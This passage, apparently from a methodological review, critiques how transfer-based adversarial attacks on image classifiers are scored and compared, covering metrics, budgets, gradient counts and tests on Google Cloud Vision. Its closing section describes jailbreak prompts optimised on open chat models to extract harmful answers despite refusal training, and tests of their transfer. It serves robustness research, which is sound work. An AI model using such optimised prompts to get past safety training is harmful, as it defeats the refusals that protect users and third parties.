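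The difference is only 1.63 points, but I-FGSM had fooled the targets on just 13.84% of images, so about one success in eight disappeared. If preprocessing removed the same proportion of the MI-FGSM successes that Zhao and colleagues recorded on Inception-v3, their 55.8% success rate would fall to about 49%. That is still well above the 37.4% in the other collection, so a missing resize or crop could explain part of the gap between the two results but probably not all of it.

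For an attacker who doesn't know the target's preprocessing, Li and colleagues advise resizing images to the surrogate's default size without cropping them. Cropping would leave the edges with no gradient and therefore no perturbation, which would weaken the attack on any target whose input includes the edges.

### Five ways to score the same answers

Suppose an attacker alters 100 images, 80 of which the target classified correctly before the attack. After the attack, the target misclassifies 32 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20, for a total of 50. The surrogate misclassifies 90 of the altered images, and the target misclassifies 48 of those 90.

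| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors over all images | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Errors over images first classified correctly | 32 of 80 | 40% |
| Fooling rate, among examples that fooled the surrogate | 48 of 90 | 53.3% |
| Target accuracy over all images | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Target accuracy over images first classified correctly | 48 of 80 | 60% |

The attack caused 32 new errors, and only the rules restricted to images the target classified correctly before the attack isolate them. The first rule, which Wang and colleagues use, also counts 18 errors that the target made without the attack. Accuracy also reflects those 18 errors unless researchers filter the images first, as Li and colleagues did.

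The fooling rate counts only images that fool the surrogate, so an attack can raise it by failing on the surrogate for the images that would have been hardest to transfer. Suppose a second attack fools the surrogate on only 40 of the 100 images, and the target misclassifies 28 of those and 10 of the other 60. This attack scores 38% over all images, well below the first attack's 50%, but its fooling rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%.

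Dividing by the attack's direct success on the target causes similar trouble. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a normalised rate that divides an attack's transfer success by its success when run directly on the target, to allow for targets that are hard to fool by any route. In the paper's tests on an adversarially trained ViT-B, PGD transferred on 8.4% of images and OPS, a much more elaborate attack, on 9.0%. When run directly on that target, PGD succeeded on 42.0% and OPS on only 17.4%. The normalised rates are therefore 20% and 52%, so OPS appears more than twice as transferable, almost entirely because it is the weaker direct attack.

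### The ordinary errors of an adversarially trained model

Wang and colleagues report that I-FGSM scores 39.7% and FGSM 40.0% on an adversarially trained target, while I-FGSM scores 36.5% on the undefended VGG-16. Their formula counts every wrong answer, including mistakes the model would make without an attack, and adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. The higher I-FGSM score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the adversarially trained target is easier to fool.

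The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), a study of adversarial training that uses less compute. Wong, Rice and Kolter trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet against perturbations of 2/255 and another against 4/255. Without any attack, the first classified 60.90% of images correctly and the second 55.45%, giving error rates of 39.1% and 44.55%.

If Wang and colleagues used the first model, and it makes errors on their 1,000 images at its usual rate, I-FGSM added about 0.6 points, or six images. If they used the second, the score under attack is lower than the model's usual error rate, which would mean their images are easier than average. A citation alone doesn't identify the version, and neither model's usual error rate was measured on these images, so the exact share of the score due to ordinary error is unknown. Running the model once on the unaltered images would show it.

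The other attacks' scores also suggest that most of the 39.7% is ordinary error. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM score 36.5%, 57.9% and 70.8% on VGG-16, but 39.7%, 40.6% and 41.9% on the adversarially trained model. A large, constant number of errors unrelated to the attacks would produce this pattern. Subtracting 39.1 from the adversarially trained model's scores leaves 0.6, 1.5 and 2.8 points, so VMI-FGSM may cause nearly twice as many new errors as MI-FGSM, although their scores are only 1.3 points apart. The subtraction is rough, because an attack sometimes corrects an answer that was wrong before.

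Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by using 500 images that every model in the comparison classified correctly before the attack. With a budget of 4/255 and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of these images. OPS, the best-scoring attack, fooled it on 2.2%. The smaller budget accounts for some of the difference from 39.7%, but the rate could not have been close to 0.4% if the study had counted ordinary errors as successes.

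### Averaging over targets

Wang and colleagues average each attack's success rate over thirteen models, including the surrogate. Success on the surrogate isn't transfer, because the attack computed its gradients on that model. MI-FGSM's reported average is 38.3%, which includes 99.9% on the surrogate. Its average over the other twelve models is 33.1%. The table repeats this calculation for several attacks.

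| Attack | Reported average, surrogate included | Mean of the other twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| I-FGS²M | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% |

Including the surrogate in the average raises the scores of iterative attacks, which fool it almost every time, more than the score of FGSM, which fools it on only 49.2% of images. This can change the ranking. I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM, two later refinements of I-FGSM, are ahead of FGSM in the reported averages but behind it by two or three points on the twelve models that the attack didn't use. MI-FGSM stays ahead of FGSM when the surrogate is excluded, but its lead falls from 8.0 points to 4.5.

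An overall mean also depends on how many models of each kind the researchers included. MI-FGSM averages 49.6% on the three other convolutional networks, 22.8% on the four transformers and 31.5% on the five defences. The defended group also contains the model whose ordinary errors probably make up most of its score. An error rate of 39% on one model in thirteen adds 3 points to every attack's average.

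### Fooling one model, several models or all of them

An average success rate of 40% could mean that the same images fool every target or that different images fool different ones. Yu and colleagues proposed three protocols to distinguish these cases and applied each to their 18 models.

Protocol 1 combines the models into one classifier and records how often the attack fools it. Yu and colleagues' introduction describes this as averaging the models' logits, the raw scores a network gives each class, but a later section describes averaging their output probabilities. The two methods can give different results. Suppose three models choose between two classes. One model's logit for the correct class is 10 higher than its logit for the wrong class, and in each of the other two models it is 2 lower. The average margin is (10 − 2 − 2)/3 = +2, so the combined classifier is right. If the logits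 are first converted to probabilities, the models give the correct class about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12. These average 0.41, so the combined classifier is wrong and the attack succeeds. Anyone rebuilding the protocol would need the code to know which version produced the results.

Protocol 2 gives the average number of models that an example fools. Protocol 3 counts an example only if it fools all 18.

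| Attack and surrogate | Combined classifier fooled | Average number fooled | All 18 fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ResNet-50 | 2.68% | 4.22 | 0.10% |
| LinBP, ResNet-50 | 13.44% | 8.29 | 0.52% |
| SGM, ResNet-50 | 21.62% | 7.74 | 1.22% |
| DI, ResNet-50 | 14.24% | 7.01 | 0.68% |
| DI, ViT-B/16 | 36.62% | 9.40 | 5.56% |

LinBP fools more models on average than SGM, but SGM does better on the other two protocols. This fits their results on individual targets, where LinBP does better on convolutional networks and SGM does better on the transformers. An attack can raise its average by fooling easy models more often, but it scores on protocol 3 only if it fools the hardest ones.

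The surrogate seems to be counted in protocol 2 as well. For DI from ResNet-50, the success rates on the individual models add up to 7.08 fooled models per example with the surrogate and 6.08 without it, and the reported figure is 7.01. An attack therefore starts with roughly one model already fooled.

The entry for VMI built on Inception-v3 must contain an error. The reported average is 0.06 models fooled per example, but 1.40% of examples reportedly fool all 18 models, which alone would bring the average to at least 0.014 × 18 = 0.25.

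Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated transferability. The low scores on protocol 3 support this only if transferability means fooling every model. Adding a target model can lower the score but never raise it, so a single hard model limits the score. DI from ResNet-50 fools the large transformer ViT-L/16 on 2.88% of images, so its protocol 3 score couldn't be much higher than that, however well it did on the other models. An attacker facing a single unknown service doesn't need to fool all 18 models, and the spread of success rates across individual targets would be a better guide to that risk.

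### What a larger budget allows

A budget of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 1.6% of its range, 8/255 by up to 3.1% and 16/255 by up to 6.3%. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that 16/255, though common, exaggerates transfer, because a perturbation that large may damage the image's content and so fool models that share no particular weakness. They recommend 4/255 as the main test and targeted attacks as a further check, since general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one specified wrong answer.

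The adversarial examples were built on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested on three newer networks, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B. The success rates are averages over these three targets.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
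| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

OPS averages a 91.2% success rate in Wang and colleagues' review, but that average includes results on the surrogate and counts images the models misclassify without an attack. Here it scores 71.9% at the same budget of 16/255 and 14.3% at 4/255. At 4/255 it still fools its own surrogate on 96.4% of images, so the drop is in how well the attack transfers to other models. The ranking also changes with the budget, as P2FA's 13-point lead over FAP at 16/255 disappears at 4/255.

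The results don't establish that image damage explains the high scores at 16/255. PGD had the same budget and reached only 6.2%, so large changes in an arbitrary direction are not enough to fool these targets. OPS may find directions that many models share but that only work with a large perturbation. However, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that noise not aimed at any specific model made at least one model misclassify 9,615 images, about half of those tested. A useful control would be to add random noise of 16/255 to the same 500 images and measure how often each target misclassifies them.

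The choice of surrogate also matters at the larger budget. PGD examples built on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255 fooled four ordinary networks on 78.5% of images on average, more than OPS achieved with the ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate. At 4/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images. The surrogates differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget, but it fits the idea that robust surrogates need a large budget to be useful against ordinary targets.

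Li and colleagues' results at 8/255 show that transfer can still be common with a smaller budget. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their stronger optimiser cut the average accuracy of nine targets to 35.70%. All the images were classified correctly beforehand, so the attack succeeded on an average of 64.3% of them. These results can't be combined with those of Wang, Zheng and colleagues into one curve because the attacks and targets were different.

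A paper can measure such a curve itself. Petrov and Hospedales clipped their finished images to a series of budgets from 0 to 150 levels, in steps of five. This saves computation, but an attack designed for a smaller budget might do better than one designed for a larger budget and then clipped. Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks changed with the budget, and that one attack, IR, transferred better to convolutional networks at 16/255 than at 32/255. Papers therefore need to state the budget when they claim that one attack transfers better than another.

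### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a sample of images would come out slightly differently on another sample. If the true rate is p and the researchers draw n images at random, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

| True success rate | 500 images | 1,000 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
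| 10% | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points | ±0.8 points |
| 50% | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |

These margins account only for the choice of images, and random seeds add further variation. Using five times as many images reduces the margin by a factor of about 2.2, so 5,000 images are still too few to estimate a success rate to within half a percentage point.

The margins are too pessimistic for comparing two attacks on the same images, because an image that is easy for one attack is usually easy for the other. Only the images on which the attacks disagree affect the comparison. If b images fool the target only under attack A, and c only under attack B, the difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

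$$SE_{diff} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on about half of 1,000 images, with 60 images where only A succeeds and 30 where only B does. A leads by 3 points with a standard error of 0.94 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating the two success rates as independent samples would give a standard error of 2.2 points, and the same lead would look consistent with chance. Readers can do the first calculation only if the researchers publish the outcome for each image.

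Neither formula accounts for how the images were selected. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* compared two subsets of similar size from one dataset and got completely different transfer results. In its experiments, 585 images transferred fewer than 5 times, while 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. A random draw will usually include both kinds in about the same proportions as the dataset, but a filter can favour one of them. Requiring every model to classify the original correctly probably favours images that are hard to attack, and the effect should grow as researchers add models to the comparison. Using a larger sample with the same filter will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the shift in the rate.

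## Whether a claimed improvement survives an equal comparison

A new attack can beat its baseline on the same images and models, by a margin too large to be chance, even if its new idea contributes nothing. Its developers may have let it compute more gradients or run for more steps than the baseline, given it stronger input transformations, or tuned its settings more carefully. When benchmark teams removed some of these advantages, several well-known improvements shrank or disappeared.

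### Counting gradients

Gradient computations account for most of an iterative attack's running time. A ten-step attack with one gradient per step, such as MI-FGSM, computes 10 gradients per image, while a ten-step attack with 20 gradients per step computes 200. A paper could truthfully describe both attacks as "10 steps, ε = 16/255".

Variance tuning has the advantage of using more computation than its baseline. At Wang and He's settings, VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step, compared with one for MI-FGSM.

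A baseline could use as many gradients as the attack it is compared with by running more steps. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on an ordinary ResNet-50, running MI for five times as many steps brought it to within a point of VMI's original score. If VMI used its usual 21 gradients per step, MI used less than a quarter of the computation. But extra steps don't always help, since Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM peaks within ten. A baseline can also average several gradients at each step, and the comparison is fair only if the baseline uses its gradients in a way that works well for it.

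Tuning can matter as much as computing power. GAP trains a network to generate perturbations, and one setting limits their size during training. When Zhao and colleagues varied that limit from 4 to 32 levels and tested the perturbations at a limit of 16, GAP's success rate changed by about 25 points. Researchers who tune their own attack but run GAP at a poor setting could therefore report a large improvement that comes only from the difference in tuning.

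Trying many settings on the test images also produces gains by luck. Suppose 20 settings of an attack are equally good, and chance moves each measured success rate with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The highest of the 20 measured rates will average about 1.3 points above the true rate, while a baseline run only once isn't inflated in this way.

### Variance tuning and plain averaging

Li and colleagues tested whether three attacks, VT, IR and TAIG, still help when the baseline has the same resources. All three compute several gradients per step on altered copies of the image. VT (variance tuning) adds random noise to the copies. IR removes random patches of the perturbation and adds a loss term that discourages parts of the perturbation from interacting. TAIG uses integrated gradients, which combine the gradients from a series of scaled copies.

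Each attack's matched baseline applied the same kind of transformations and computed the same number of gradients, but only averaged them. On average across the ten surrogates, all three baselines did better than their matched attacks. This was also true when the researchers limited the overall (L2) size of the perturbation instead of the largest change to a pixel value. They concluded that the transformations and the averaging may be what makes these attacks work.

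For variance tuning, the algebra points the same way. The version in the review by Wang and colleagues computes the correction at the current image. Adding it to the current gradient gives

$$\nabla_x J(x_t) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_x J(x')\big] - \nabla_x J(x_t)\Big) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_x J(x')\big]$$

The current gradient cancels, and only the neighbourhood average remains. In this version, variance tuning is the same thing as averaging over noisy copies.

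Wang and He's original algorithm uses the correction from the previous step, so the cancellation is incomplete. Suppose that for one entry, the current gradient is 0.02 and the neighbourhood average is −0.03. At the previous step, the gradient was 0.06 and the average was −0.01, so the correction is −0.01 − 0.06 = −0.07. The original algorithm then uses 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05, while plain averaging uses −0.03. The two values have the same sign here, and they should usually be close when consecutive images are close. The original method therefore uses a slightly outdated average, which may be why the plain version did better.

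Most of the earlier evidence favours VMI over MI-FGSM, but VMI also used about 21 times as many gradients, so this evidence doesn't show that the variance correction caused the improvement.

The review's results are consistent with this view of IR and TAIG. IR was within 1.5 points of MI-FGSM on each of the thirteen models, and TAIG did worse than MI-FGSM on every model except the surrogate, where the two were practically equal. The review doesn't report how many gradients each attack used, so this is weaker evidence than a matched test.

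Wang and colleagues complain of unfair comparisons, pointing out that several later gradient-based attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM. Ten of the 21 attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in their table have a lower average. But their own comparison is open to the same complaint. AI-FGTM, one of the attacks they name, needs only one gradient per step according to its printed formula, so the fair comparison is with MI-FGSM, which also uses one. AI-FGTM still loses, 36.3% to 38.3%, but the gap is 2 points rather than the 16 points between it and VMI-FGSM.

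### A stronger base optimiser

Input transformations can also strengthen an attack without requiring more gradient computations. Li and colleagues searched combinations of existing techniques and found one that was far stronger than I-FGSM. At each step, it adds uniform noise to the image, randomly drops half of the perturbation's patches, resizes and pads the image as in DI, and shifts it as in TI. It updates the image with PI-FGSM, a form of momentum that computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image.

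This combination lowered the targets' mean accuracy from 91.58% to 42.42%, a gain of 49 points from techniques that were all already public. The choice of momentum made almost no difference, as ordinary MI-FGSM in place of PI-FGSM gave 42.46%. Momentum alone, without the transformations, had reached only 87.64%. (Readers comparing collections should note that "PI-FGSM" in Wang and colleagues' review refers to a different attack, which spreads excess changes to neighbouring pixels.)

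Papers often test a new idea by adding it to I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Li and colleagues added each idea to I-FGSM and also to their own stronger optimiser. With I-FGSM, NAA performed best. It estimates how much each unit in a middle layer contributes to the surrogate's output and suppresses the important ones. The table gives the targets' mean accuracy (lower means a stronger attack).

| Test | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with NAA | Stronger optimiser | Stronger optimiser with NAA |
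|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison, ε = 8/255 | 91.58% | 72.65% | 42.42% | 42.60% |
| 15 additional targets, ε = 8/255 | 93.36% | 79.27% | 52.65% | 53.48% |
| Main comparison, ε = 16/255 | 83.71% | 44.67% | 22.73% | 22.93% |
| Three adversarially trained targets, ε = 8/255 | 96.25% | 94.80% | 94.72% | 94.27% |

NAA's 19-point advantage in the main comparison disappears with the stronger optimiser, as does its advantage on the additional targets and at the larger budget. NAA keeps a half-point lead on the adversarially trained targets.

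NAA's effect varied between surrogates in ways the averages don't show. With the stronger optimiser, NAA still lowered accuracy by 5.3 points when the surrogate was MLP-Mixer and by 4.0 when it was Inception-v3, but raised it by 2.3 when it was ResNet-50. Someone who used only Inception-v3 as a surrogate, as many early papers did, would have concluded that NAA still worked.

Combining NAA with the transformations brings little, perhaps because both keep the attack from depending on peculiarities of one surrogate. The layers that worked best for NAA fit this explanation. On DeiT-B, NAA worked best at layer 4 with I-FGSM and at layer 12, much closer to the output, with the stronger optimiser. With the transformations in place, attacking middle-layer features no longer seemed to have an advantage over attacking features near the output.

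FIA, an earlier attack on middle-layer features, cut mean accuracy to 80.07% with I-FGSM but weakened the stronger optimiser. Combining the two left mean accuracy at 54.14%, almost 12 points higher than with the optimiser alone. ILA, which enlarges a feature change found by a first attack, did better. It lowered accuracy from 22.73% to 17.69% at 16/255 but made no difference on the fifteen additional targets at 8/255.

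SGM, PNA and SE still helped when used with the stronger optimiser. PNA, which is designed for vision transformers, ignores the gradient through part of their attention mechanism.

| Technique and surrogate | Accuracy reduction with I-FGSM | Accuracy reduction with the stronger optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| SGM on EfficientNetV2-M | 15.8 points | 25.2 points |
| SGM on Swin-B | 4.3 points | 21.0 points |
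| PNA on DeiT-B | 3.1 points | 16.8 points |
| SE on DeiT-B | 1.1 points | 18.0 points |

A weak base optimiser can therefore make a technique look either less or more useful than it is. With I-FGSM alone, SE would seem to help very little on DeiT-B, and NAA would look like a large advance. These examples are among the most favourable for the three techniques, and SE slightly weakened the stronger attack on ViT-B. Still, the examples show that the stronger optimiser left plenty of room for improvement, so a floor effect doesn't explain NAA's failure to help.

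Zhao and colleagues found that rankings depended less on the base attack. When they added DI or MI to attacks from other categories, the ranking within each category stayed largely the same. However, they added one well-known technique at a time, whereas Li and colleagues' optimiser combines five. A single addition may be too weak to make the new ideas redundant.

### DI and its successors

DI dates from 2019 and is one of the simplest input transformations. Several later papers introduce attacks with other transformations and report better transfer. Zhao and colleagues compared DI with four of these attacks as part of their evaluation of 23 attacks and 11 defences, and DI performed best.

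The papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix compared attacks using several transformed copies of the image per step with DI and TI run on one copy. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT with 20 copies succeeded on 68.62% of images and DI with one copy on 65.38%. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.46%, about 8 points more than VT.

Zhao and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points over five runs for seven attacks with random elements, so an 8-point gap is unlikely to be noise. They note that none of the papers that introduced the 23 attacks included a statistical analysis. The TI paper did not compare TI directly with DI.

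In the main evaluation, all five attacks used five copies and 50 steps, for a total of 250 gradients per image. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the perturbation budget was 16/255.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI (2019) | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI (2020) | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
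| VT (2021) | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix (2021) | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI had the highest success rate on every undefended target, though it led VT by only one percentage point on ViT-B/16. It also led against PubDef, a defence trained on transferred examples, succeeding on 85.5% of images to VT's 79.1%. VT did better than DI, by 19.1% to 16.1%, against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model.

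Zhao and colleagues explain the ranking by "input diversity", which they measure as the change a transformation causes in the surrogate's score for its top answer. DI has the highest value, at 0.23, followed by TI at 0.0017, SI at 0.00039, VT at 0.000091 and Admix at −0.035. The explanation is plausible for DI but weaker for the others. VT beats TI on two of the four targets even though its value is about 19 times smaller. Admix has the lowest value only because the change is negative, and if the size of the change matters, it should rank second.

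The review by Wang and colleagues offers a partial check on the effect of the number of copies. In it, ordinary DI scores an average of 49.6% and Admix 56.6%. DEM, which averages gradients over several images resized by different factors, is close to a multi-copy version of DI and scores 68.1%. Some of DEM's gain over DI may come from the different resizing factors rather than the number of copies.

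The review also shows that DI doesn't beat every later attack. Of the fifteen input transformation attacks listed after DEM, seven score higher, seven score lower and one ties with it. L2T reaches 76.4% and OPS 91.2%. These attacks may also use more gradients than DEM, but the published table doesn't include gradient counts. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that DI outperforms some later methods, but they saw a clear upward trend in attack performance over seven years. Unequal comparisons have hidden the lack of progress in some attacks, but the field as a whole has probably improved.

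### Targeted attacks that stop too early

The number of steps matters especially for targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson argued in *On Success and Simplicity* (2021) that researchers had judged such attacks before they converged, when more steps would still have improved them.

Stopping attacks early can reverse their ranking. Suppose targeted attack A succeeds on 8% of images after 10 steps and never exceeds 12%, while targeted attack B succeeds on 5% after 10 steps and 40% after 300. A ten-step comparison would rank A higher and make it look as if targeted attacks hardly transfer.

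Some attacks still perform poorly when run for more steps. Zhao and colleagues ran three momentum attacks for longer with a targeted goal. MI and a variant called NI peaked early and then got worse, with success rates below 3% throughout. The third, the look-ahead momentum in Li and colleagues' optimiser, eventually reached 9.4% on average. Untargeted attacks can also be stopped too early. Zhao and colleagues needed 50 steps for input transformation attacks to converge, so a ten-step limit favours momentum attacks, which converge quickly.

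Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps in their review, and some transferred well from a ResNet-50 surrogate. L2T made VGG-16 give the chosen wrong answer on 80.5% of images, and Swin on 84.3%. SU reached only 6.2% on VGG-16, even with 300 steps. Yu and colleagues had found targeted success rates close to zero on most models, which probably reflects the attacks and settings they used more than a general limit on targeted transfer.

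In the review's table of targeted results, the four input transformation attacks designed for targeted use average 20.7%, and the five adapted from untargeted use average 31.9%. The best of the four, Everywhere, scores 41.3%, while L2T, which was designed as an untargeted attack, scores 56.6%. These results don't support the review's statement that attacks designed for targeted use generally outperform untargeted ones. The review included the five as representative untargeted attacks, but they are among the stronger ones in its untargeted table, so the comparison may overstate how well untargeted attacks perform as a group. Even so, a new targeted attack that beats only other targeted attacks may be weaker than an existing untargeted attack that nobody has adapted.

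### Plain averaging over several surrogates

The obvious baseline for ensemble attacks is to weight the surrogate models equally. Wang and colleagues call this "suboptimal" and conclude that methods that adjust the weights or reconcile the surrogates' gradients outperform it, citing SVRE, AdaEA, CWA and SMER.

Their own results support the claim for only one of the four. The second column gives the reported average over thirteen models, including the four surrogates (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). The third column gives the mean over the other nine models (four transformers and five defences).

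| Method | Reported average | Mean of the nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 52.6% |
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 51.4% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 51.7% |
| CWA | 59.7% | 43.2% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Ghost | 43.9% | 30.1% |

SVRE, SMER and CWA all score below plain averaging, whether or not the surrogates are included. AdaEA scores 0.3 points above plain averaging in the reported average. That lead comes from two defences, HGD and NRP, where AdaEA is ahead by 3.3 and 1.7 points. On the four transformers, AdaEA is behind, at 54.1% against 54.4%. With 1,000 images, a 0.3-point lead is too small to establish that adjusting the weights helps.

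Zheng and colleagues found something similar when they combined pairs of attacks. SIA, their strongest untargeted attack, succeeded on 78.5% of images when paired with simple averaging of the surrogates' raw scores and on 77.1% when paired with CWA. Brau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about methods that adjust the weights using the target's outputs.

MBA clearly beats plain averaging. It retrains a surrogate so that the attack can sample many slightly different versions of it, without changing the weighting. The retraining adds computation that a count of gradients per image leaves out, although an attacker has to do it only once. Li and colleagues had also found MBA the best way to retrain a ResNet-50 surrogate for use with their stronger optimiser. Because they invented the method, support from another group, Wang and colleagues, is valuable.

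However, the table may not compare the methods equally. According to its caption, every method attacked all four surrogates together. But Ghost succeeded on 99.3% of images against ResNet-50 and on only 77.4% against VGG-16, 70.6% against MobileNet-v2 and 51.6% against Inception-v3, while plain averaging succeeded on at least 99.4% against each of the four. Ghost's scores look like those of an attack built on randomly altered variants of ResNet-50 alone. LGV's 80.6% on Inception-v3 makes it similarly doubtful that LGV attacked all four.

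If Ghost and LGV used only ResNet-50, plain averaging had the advantage of three more architectures, and the fair baseline for them would be MI-FGSM on ResNet-50, which averages 38.3%. Both beat it, LGV by more than 20 points. MBA may also have used a single architecture, which would make its lead over the four-model average more impressive than it looks in the table.

### What a fixed protocol can take away

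An attack may do badly in a benchmark because the benchmark doesn't allow the settings it was designed for, so equal settings aren't necessarily neutral. A method may need several copies of the input, more steps or a particular companion technique to work. A benchmark that rules these out is testing a different attack under the same name.

The objection is strongest for Admix. The original method combines image mixing with SI's rescaling, but Zhao and colleagues implemented each attack with only its core technique, so their Admix seems to have mixed images without rescaling them. This could explain why it came last of the five. Wang and colleagues found that Admix beats DI, but their comparison may unfairly favor Admix if it averaged over several copies and DI used one. Neither study compares the complete Admix with DI using the same number of gradients for both. Li and colleagues' one-copy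 versions of SI and Admix raise the same difficulty.

The reply is weaker for VT. Zhao and colleagues also removed VT's usual momentum, but they removed DI's too, and they used 20 copies, the number that Wang and He had chosen for VT. Li and colleagues kept VT's original settings, except that they ran it for 100 steps at 8/255 instead of ten at 16/255. An unsuitable number of steps might have weakened VT, but the matched baseline ran for the same number and had not been tuned for it either.

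Li and colleagues gave NAA a fairer test than most methods. They chose the best layer for each surrogate on separate tuning images, and did so again for the stronger optimiser. But they selected that optimiser by searching for the combination that worked best without NAA. A different set of transformations might suit NAA better, since NAA already averages over altered copies of the image when it estimates which units matter.

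Scores on the surrogate models suggest that the CWA and SMER attacks may not have been fully optimised. CWA fooled ResNet-50, one of its own surrogates, on only 87.1% of images, while plain averaging fooled it on 99.4%. SMER fooled the four surrogates on only 95.0% to 96.6% of images. Ten steps may have been too few for these two methods, or their settings may have been wrong for these surrogates. SVRE and AdaEA fooled every surrogate on at least 98.8% of images, so incomplete optimisation is a poor explanation for why they didn't clearly beat plain averaging.

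## Replication on commercial services and language models

Most of the targets so far have been downloadable models, so researchers can load the same weights years later and repeat the test. A commercial service returns only its outputs, and the provider can change the model, preprocessing or filters without renaming the service. Publishing the attack code, settings and images lets others run the same attack, but not necessarily against the same system. If they get a lower success rate, the original figure may have been wrong or the service may have changed.

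### One hundred images on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues ran PGD and 23 transfer attacks against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service whose architecture and training data they did not know. As in their main evaluation, they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. To limit the cost, they submitted 100 randomly selected images per attack instead of 5,000.

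The service has its own list of labels, so the researchers couldn't score its output against ImageNet's labels. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the service's top label for an image. PGD succeeded on 55% of images, and the 23 transfer attacks succeeded on 59% to 94%. In the table below, IAA is an attack that modifies the surrogate, and GAPF is the generator-based attack mentioned earlier.

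| Attack | Inception-v3 | Google Cloud Vision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 55% |
| MI | 55.8% | 61% |
| VT | 67.1% | 61% |
| DI | 69.8% | 65% |
| IAA | 83.9% | 79% |
| GAPF | 99.2% | 94% |

DI leads PGD by 26 points on Inception-v3 but by only 10 on the commercial service. The scoring rule may partly explain the smaller gap. If the service's labels overlap, a harmless alteration could change its top label from "dog" to "mammal" and count as a success. Such changes would raise every attack's score and narrow the gaps between attacks, as ordinary errors do with an adversarially trained classifier. Suppose 30% of the images would change label after any small alteration. PGD's 55% would then mean that it fooled the service on 36% of the remaining images, and DI's 65% that it fooled the service on 50% of them. Submitting the same photographs with random noise would measure this effect.

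The sample is also only 100 images, so a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The eight attacks based on momentum or input transformations all scored between 59% and 67%, too close together to rank. GAPF's 39-point lead over PGD is about seven times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But in a user study by Zhao and colleagues, ten people judged images from generative attacks such as GAPF to have the lowest visual quality, so part of GAPF's lead may come from more visible changes to the images.

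Anyone who repeats the test should submit the unaltered photographs along with the saved adversarial images. If the service labels the unaltered photographs differently than before, it has probably changed since the first test. Matching labels are weaker evidence that the service is unchanged, because an update could affect only how it labels altered images.

### Prompts optimised on one language model and scored on another

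Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. Researchers can check whether jailbreaks transfer by optimising a prompt on an open model and testing it on another. Zou, Wang and colleagues claimed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that their prompts transferred reliably. They optimised the prompts on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and reported success on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

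Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the claim on 13 open models. They optimised three triggers, their word for the optimised text, on each of three sets of surrogates from the original work. They measured how much each trigger raised the rate of harmful answers to 25 requests. Measuring the increase matters because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. In their tests on AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, Koala-7B did so 32% of the time and Guanaco-7B 16%.

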